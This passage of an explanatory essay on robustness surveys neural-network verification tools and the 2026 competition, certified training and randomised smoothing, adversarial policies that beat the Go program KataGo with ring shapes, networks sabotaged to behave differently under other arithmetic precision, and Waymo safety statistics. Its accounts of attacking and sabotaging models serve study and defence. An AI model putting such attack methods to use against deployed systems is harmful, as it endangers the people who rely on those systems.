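must get the same label as x\*. Researchers call this region a *ball*, and they can measure the distance in several ways. The most common is the largest change in any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps.

For a picture with 3,072 values, such a ball around a known input fills at most about one part in 10^3694 of the input space, but it still has too many dimensions to test on a grid.

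### Bounding the output over a whole region

Verification tools instead calculate limits on what the network can output anywhere in the ball, a method called *bound propagation*. Take a tiny network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic keeps track of only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

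The range [−1, 2] is correct but too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x. A value of −1 would require ReLU(x) = 0, which means x = 0, and ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which means x = 2. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses many pairs of ReLUs like this one to build networks that are hard to verify.

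Splitting the range at x = 1 and keeping the expressions in terms of x gives the exact range, [0, 1]. Below 1, ReLU(x − 1) is 0, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1. Above 1, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Splitting alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic on the upper half still gives [0, 2].

Each split can double the work, so tools first try to enclose every ReLU between two straight lines. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most x/2, and ReLU(x) is x. So f(x) is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1), which is 1. This also gives [0, 1] without a split, but the result depends on choosing good lines. If the lower line had been the horizontal line at 0, which also lies below ReLU(x − 1), the upper limit would have been 2.

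For a classifier, the tool calculates a lower bound on each margin, which is the right label's score minus another label's score. If all the bounds are positive, the label cannot change anywhere in the ball. If one is negative, either the ball contains an adversarial example or the bound is too loose. The tool then splits the problem, for example by treating one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other, and calculates new bounds for each half. It discards the pieces it has proved and keeps splitting the others, a procedure called *branch and bound*. Most tools also search for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging the image in the direction that most reduces a margin.

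Reluplex also split ReLUs, but newer tools can work on many pieces at once on a graphics processor. Szász and colleagues call a tool *sound* if everything it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic.

### The 2026 competition

The developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. Thirteen tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

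| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 8% | 955 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool. It searches for a counterexample, then tries two standard ways of calculating bounds, and never splits the problem into smaller ones. Agate's score mostly reflects a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it submitted.

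The ACAS Xu properties made up 186 of the instances. Earlier attempts to verify some of these properties had taken days or never finished. Three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of the instances came from tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances on networks of up to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The organisers of that set had already removed the easiest instances.

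The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG-16, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. But it proved only 123 of 200 instances for two small vision transformers with no more than 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

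Vibecheck, which came second, is by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, the same Bak who traced ACAS Xu's collisions backwards. They wrote it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, running mostly on Claude Opus 4.8. It combines established methods with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. It outperformed tools that research groups had developed for years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

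### Checking the checkers

Anyone who relies on these proofs also relies on the tool's code. If two tools disagree, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run it through the network. But if no tool finds a counterexample, they usually can't tell a correct proof from a mistaken one.

On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The transformer set's designers had also removed images for which they could find an adversarial example, so a tool could probably have answered "proved" every time without being caught.

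One remedy is to build networks whose correct answers are known in advance. Troxell and colleagues start one of theirs with the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. Whatever comes next, however large and tangled, receives the same value throughout the region, so the label cannot change. Tests with such networks exposed problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular tools.

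The α,β-CROWN team took the opposite approach and contributed a set with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Their tool's only wrong answer in the main track was on this set. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as processor makers already do for arithmetic.

### What a provable network costs

Ordinary image classifiers can rarely be proved robust, because their labels usually change somewhere in the ball around an input. Developers can improve this with *certified training*, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs over a whole ball around each training image and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong label. This makes the network more robust and easier to verify.

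Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the tool also proves that the label cannot change:

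| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

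Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The normal-width network for ε = 8/255 labels 57.19 per cent correctly, and only 35.49 per cent come with a proof that the label stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to eight steps out of 255. This accuracy is too low for use in a car, even though the proof covers only changes that are hard to see.

The time limit also makes some comparisons uncertain. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one. But if every image whose run timed out is robust, the true figures are 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 for the normal one, so nobody knows which is more robust. The 2,994 runs that timed out used about five weeks of computing in total.

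### Building in a speed limit

The rod's maker could let each test settle a stretch of loads because physics limited how fast the bend could change. Designers can build a similar limit into a network. Suppose a two-class network outputs a single score and chooses the class by its sign. If the score changes by at most K times the distance the image moves, the label cannot change within a distance of

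|f(x)| / K.

With a score of 0.6 and K = 1, the radius is 0.6. Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A single run of the network is enough, with no branching or time limit.

Finding a small K for a deep network is the hard part. Multiplying the limits of all the layers always gives a valid K, but that K can be far too large. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a K of 1,024, even if the network as a whole never changes nearly that fast. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using weight matrices that preserve distances, as a rotation does, so that the product stays at 1.

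Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained versions with 1 to 2 billion and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 per cent at a radius of 1. These are worst-case guarantees, and network size is not the obstacle here that it is for branch and bound. The designers restrict what the network can compute so that they know how it behaves between tested inputs.

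### Voting under noise

*Randomised smoothing* works with any classifier, because it never looks inside. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, which must be more than one half, the vote cannot change within a straight-line distance of

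R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a fraction p of a bell curve below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from working out how fast p can fall as the image moves. It falls fastest when the boundary between the labels is flat and the image moves straight toward it. With p = 0.99, a flat boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away. When the image reaches it, half the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. With a boundary of any other shape and the same p, the image can move at least as far before the vote is tied.

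Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. By the 3/n rule, 300 noisy copies that all get the same label give 95 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99. The resulting guarantee covers a whole ball, with a small chance that the stated radius is wrong. It applies to the vote, not to the network alone, so a manufacturer would have to build the voting into the product, as Bak and Tran's version of ACAS Xu does with rounding.

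More samples soon add little to the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, they support only p = 0.99997, which gives a radius of 4σ. Reaching 5σ would take more than ten million copies. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) also puts the practical maximum at about 4σ.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture, and networks that weren't trained on noisy images classify them poorly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for several earlier methods on CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of all the pixel changes. At a radius of 0.5, one of these methods reached a certified accuracy of 69.8 per cent with a network trained on noisy images, but 10.2 per cent with a normally trained one, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. At a radius of 3, the noise-trained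 network's certified accuracy fell to 29.2 per cent.

Researchers are still improving the method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) concerns a version in which another network removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. Denoising leaves errors in the image, and training the classifier to tolerate them raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 per cent at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8 per cent at a radius of 1. The 2026 method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a straight-line approximation of the network near the image. It is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing and certifies more images.

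### Smoothing and high dimensions

The formula for R does not include the number of inputs d, but d affects how far the noise moves an image. Noise on every pixel moves the image by about σ√d, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5. To guarantee its label for changes of at most 2, the network has to recognise images that noise has moved by about 28.

The same radius also allows less change per pixel in a larger image when the change is spread evenly over all pixels. With d values, a distance of R allows each value to change by R/√d. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows a change of just over five steps of 1/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one step in an image with VGG-16's 150,528 inputs.

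*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that other kinds of noise do not solve this. For a wide class of noise distributions, the largest change per pixel that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct label under noise.

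Because of that condition, collecting more information about the classifier could avoid the limit. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses this approach in theory. In practice it can be slow, and one early method of this kind was 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing. According to the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), only one method then had both a proof and a possible solution to the problem of dimension. That method also samples the classifier under a second noise distribution.

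### From one ball to all photographs

All these methods give results only for balls around chosen images. Two photographs of the same stop sign, taken a second apart, usually differ by more than eight steps in some pixels, so a proof about one does not cover the other. A shadow or snow on the sign takes the picture much further outside the ball.

Some of the competition's instances involve more realistic changes, but the proofs cover very little. In one set, a camera in a room moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, and the leading tools solved 99 of 100 instances. Another set tests three networks that recognise traffic signs, with pixel changes of 1 to 15 steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

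Certified accuracy gives only a statistical estimate for new photographs. If they come from the same source as the 10,000 test images, the normal-width network for ε = 8/255 should correctly label between 34.5 and 36.5 per cent of them with a proof that the label is stable throughout the ball, at 95 per cent confidence. Each proof covers the worst case inside one ball, but the percentage is an average across balls. A tool can also run on a new image when it arrives, but it can then prove only that the label is stable, so a lorry labelled as a ship could still pass.

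Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argued that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees, which weight each input by the operational profile. They pointed out that proofs of local robustness worked only for small networks or when few inputs could change. Tools have since handled much larger networks, but another of their objections still holds. Failures of image classifiers are so easy to find that nobody can start with Bloomfield and Rushby's 95 per cent confidence that a system has no faults.

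### Arithmetic in the finished product

A proof may also fail to cover the network that the manufacturer installs. Verification tools generally model a network as calculating with exact real numbers, but computers round. With standard 64-bit floating-point numbers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0 because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. The order in which a graphics processor adds up thousands of terms can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes at once.

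Szász and colleagues tested eight verification tools on networks they had sabotaged so that the behaviour depended on details of the arithmetic, such as numerical precision. One network labelled 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at another. None of the tools reliably detected this, although several of them account carefully for their own rounding errors. Using exact arithmetic in the tools would not help, because they would still be analysing a different network from the one in use.

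In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so a proof with some margin will probably still hold. The sabotage matters more if the buyer does not trust the supplier. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the hardware and the order of operations, then calculating the bounds in exactly that order and precision. Another option is to verify the program code itself, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for tools that do this.

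### Properties that hold everywhere

Some of the competition's instances cover an entire input space instead of a ball. One set contains *neural safety certificates*, networks that mark each state of a controlled machine as safe or unsafe. The tool has to prove that every state marked safe within the bounds satisfies a constraint, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and that the controller's next step from it leads to another state marked safe. By induction, a machine that starts in a state marked safe never breaks the constraint. The proof for the Pentium's division method used the same argument to show that the remainder stays within its limit.

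Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding a counterexample in the other six. The networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and their specification is exact. The guarantee covers the closed loop, but it holds only as far as the model of the machine is accurate.

A tool can also try to prove that a network is monotonic. The earlier function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and a slope of 0 after that, so it never decreases. Two tests are then enough to bound its output between x = 0 and x = 2. The function gives 0 at the first point and 1 at the second, so its output for every input between them lies in [0, 1]. In the same way, a single test of a rod at full load also covers smaller loads.

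One set in the competition includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Some of its properties require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must give a larger output, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in the set. Another set contains networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Its designers also require monotonicity, but only near chosen data points, so proofs of it cannot replace tests over the whole range. A new set tests monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances. The organisers have not yet published a description of that set, so it is unclear whether the networks ought to have been monotonic. Photographs have no sensible property of this kind to prove, because brightening a pixel does not always make a picture look less like a cat.

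## Go programs: superhuman on average, beatable by a searching opponent

Unlike image classification, the board game Go has an exact specification, because its rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it (its *liberties*), and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs have been stronger than any human for years. However, an opponent who wants the program to lose chooses its operating conditions, which is not the case for a bolt or an airliner.

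### What an Elo rating measures

Go and chess players compare their strength by *Elo rating*, a number calculated from game results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their games. A lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 points to about 91 per cent.

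KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest open-source Go program. The KataGo training site rates its networks from about 2.1 million games. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other.

An Elo rating therefore summarises average results against a particular pool of opponents. It sets no limits within which the program must win, so it is not a rating in the sense used for bolts. If a program beats everyone except one unusual opponent, whom it meets once in 1,000 games, those losses lower its win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

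The formula also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors and can fail in Go.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to find an opponent that could beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. The program then explores possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Without search, the strongest network of the time played about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than the best humans.

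One reason to expect the project to fail was that KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, which is already a kind of search for its own weaknesses. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

The attacker was another neural network, which started with random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside that network. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough, and later increased how much KataGo searched.

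The researchers' first attacker won on something close to a technicality. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

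They trained another attacker against the patched version, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. That is roughly six years on a single graphics processor. The new attacker won most of its games even when KataGo searched far more than it needed to beat any human:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
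| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 per cent. Either way, more search is hardly a practical defence, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

Game theorists measure the worst case by *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against a player than against perfect play. If both sides take each colour equally often, nobody can expect to win more than half of their games against perfect play. The attacker's win rate of 97.3 per cent therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least about 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. It could be higher, because a better attacker may exist.

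### A ring of stones

The attacker is so bad at Go that ordinary amateurs beat it, so its rating should be below theirs. But by the Elo formula, its results against KataGo put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is far stronger than any human. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

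*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, reports Wu's theory that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree. A ring has no ends, so this method may count the same liberties more than once. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu adds that a common rule of thumb for judging a group's safety also fails on rings, and that such shapes are very rare in the training data. The network extrapolates incorrectly from ordinary groups to rings.

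People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, with no help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but an amateur-level player should win essentially none. Human players have since used rings to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

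Commenters on the LessWrong post argued about whether these programs should still be called "superhuman". The word is accurate for average results against humans playing normally. It is false as a worst-case claim that the program never loses to a player whom an amateur can beat, and anyone can replay the games that disprove it.

### Three attempts at a defence

Go should be a good setting for fixing such a problem, because the attacker can only make legal moves, winning has an exact definition, and a beginner can learn to avoid the trap in a few minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each one.

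The simplest defence was to train KataGo on more positions with rings. Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from such positions, at first 0.08 per cent. This stopped the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained further, Wang and colleagues used it to win 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues then beat later versions that had more than twice as much training on ring positions.

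One of their attackers found a trick without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this "gift" attack and of the newer rings to the training data. Tseng and colleagues beat the resulting version with a larger ring.

They also ran their own arms race for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series, losing only a few per cent of games, but it did not beat the last attacker or another that the researchers trained separately.

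The remaining defence was to replace the convolutional network that KataGo used with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble with a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of top humans when given enough search, but it had the same weakness.

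| Defence | New attacker's method | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring and gift positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
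| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Most of these rates are lower than the original attacker's, and some fall quickly with more search. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the attacker with a 65 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. But attacking often took much less computing than defending. The separate attacker in the table needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used to build the program it beat.

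In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu cautioned against reading much into the shape each attacker used, since most were still rings. In a way, that makes the result worse for the defenders, because KataGo had trained on many rings and still had not learned the general idea that a person picks up from a few examples.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) that mixing convolutional and transformer layers made a network stronger and better at judging rings. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against old attacks, so this improvement is weak evidence of how the new network would do against an attacker trained against it.

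KataGo switched to transformer networks for self-play in August 2026. These are stronger than its earlier networks, but it is not yet known how they would do against a newly trained attacker. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings can combine with too many other features of a position for anyone to add every case by hand.

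Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in a different two-player game. The methods produced players that were mostly harder to exploit than one trained by a simpler method, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half of its games against each of them.

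Two events in the summer of 2026 show the gap between KataGo's average and worst-case performance. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the second game conventionally, with an opening that filled much of the board early, and then protected his lead.

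A month later Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke described messy, apparently senseless moves that draw the program along until its play collapses. He gave no win rates, but his description and the nine stones match what Pelrine had done. Someone who knows the trick can therefore give the program nine stones and still win, although the best human needs a two-stone head start to win a close match by good play.

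### What a failed search is worth

Failed attacks can make a program look safer than it is. The last attacker in the series won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, but a tester who had tried only two other attackers might have concluded that the program was nearly safe at high search. One was the separate attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits against the nine-round version. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training did not help. The other, which had a different starting point, also stalled when KataGo searched more.

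During the arms race, three of the nine versions of KataGo looked unusually robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The final attacker beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Years of use by professionals and enthusiasts also had not exposed the ring attack before 2022, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

A failed search can still support a limited claim. Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to train an attacker, each with the same method and budget, and all fail. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 such attempts would succeed. This result covers only that method and budget. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one success. If one attempt in 20 works, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of finding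 an attack.

Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computing needed to train a successful attacker. Makers of burglary safes publish similar ratings, which state how long a safe resists a given set of tools. A safe's rating depends on the tools burglars are known to carry, and the computing needed to attack KataGo likewise depends on known training methods. A better method could suddenly make that figure much lower.

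### When rare positions matter

Large rings hardly ever occur in ordinary games. If KataGo misjudges a ring in one game out of 10,000, someone who uses it to review games between friends can reasonably ignore the problem. The same reasoning justifies judging a collision-avoidance system by its average effect in real traffic, since other pilots are not trying to crash.

The reply assumes that the operational profile does not depend on where the failures lie. An opponent who wants to win will look for failures and choose moves that lead to them, which shifts the profile towards them. The opponent's control is incomplete, because KataGo chooses half the moves, but it was enough to produce a very rare shape and win more than 95 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

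The difficulty of finding a weakness protects the program only until someone finds one. Wang and colleagues needed six years of processor time to train their attacker, but Pelrine then learned the method from its published games, and players around the world could copy it without repeating the training.

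## Driverless cars: evidence weighted by the conditions met on the road

Other road users rarely try to make a driverless car crash, so its engineers can weight each condition by how often it occurs. They can also keep the car off the road in conditions it doesn't handle well, an option KataGo lacks.

### Declaring where the car may drive

The maker of a driverless car declares an operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from the drafting of new United Nations rules, defines this domain separately for each automated driving feature. The maker lists attributes, such as road type, speed limit, rainfall and light, and the permitted values of each. The values permitted for one attribute can depend on the value of another. A car might accept heavy rain at 25 miles an hour but only light rain at 65, so separate limits for speed and rain would not describe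 its domain. The wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) covers dependencies between values as well as between attributes.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its system as Level 4. A Level 4 car needs no human ready to take over, but it drives only in restricted areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents. If something fails, the car has to stop safely by itself.

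Narrowing the domain can also be a quick repair. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The FAA took a similar approach when it cut the Electra's cruising speed.

Another recall concerned cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect the zones. Waymo could not exclude only the construction zones from the domain, because the software did not reliably recognise them. A limit on the domain is only useful if the car or its operator can tell when the car has reached it.

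### Known and unknown scenarios

A driverless car can drive into a construction zone with every part working as designed, because the design is inadequate for that situation. The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards of this kind. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and programming faults.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

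| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | the car handles it, and engineers have evidence of this | engineers know that the car can cause harm here |
| **Unknown** | the car would handle it, but nobody has checked | the car can cause harm here, and nobody knows |

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or limiting the conditions in which it may drive. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and long test drives, and handle any they find in the same way. They must then argue that the risk from both groups is acceptably low.

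Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often a car will meet new kinds of unusual events, even though nobody can list those kinds in advance. Suppose they record 10,000 unusual events and sort them into kinds, and 50 of the kinds occur exactly once. They divide 50 by 10,000 to estimate that about 0.5 per cent of future unusual events will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

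### The 275 million miles

Another approach is to ignore the kinds of scenario and count miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, the cars would need

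3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, for 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. The calculation became a standard argument that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million through March, which suggests that Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it has almost certainly passed 275 million since.

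That does not settle the question about deaths. The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. The calculation also treats all the miles as tests of the same car, although Waymo has changed its software many times. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

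### Waymo compared with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the data support firmer conclusions about injury rates. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human baseline, it uses police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets.

Waymo then reweights this human baseline to its own operational profile, matching where its cars drive within each city. Location makes a large difference, as human drivers in the baseline have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

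The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Waymo calculates 95 per cent intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, the usual one for counts of rare events. Applying that method to these counts, and treating the human baseline as exact, gives the intervals in the last column:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
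|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. There were 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. There were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, but this difference could be due to chance.

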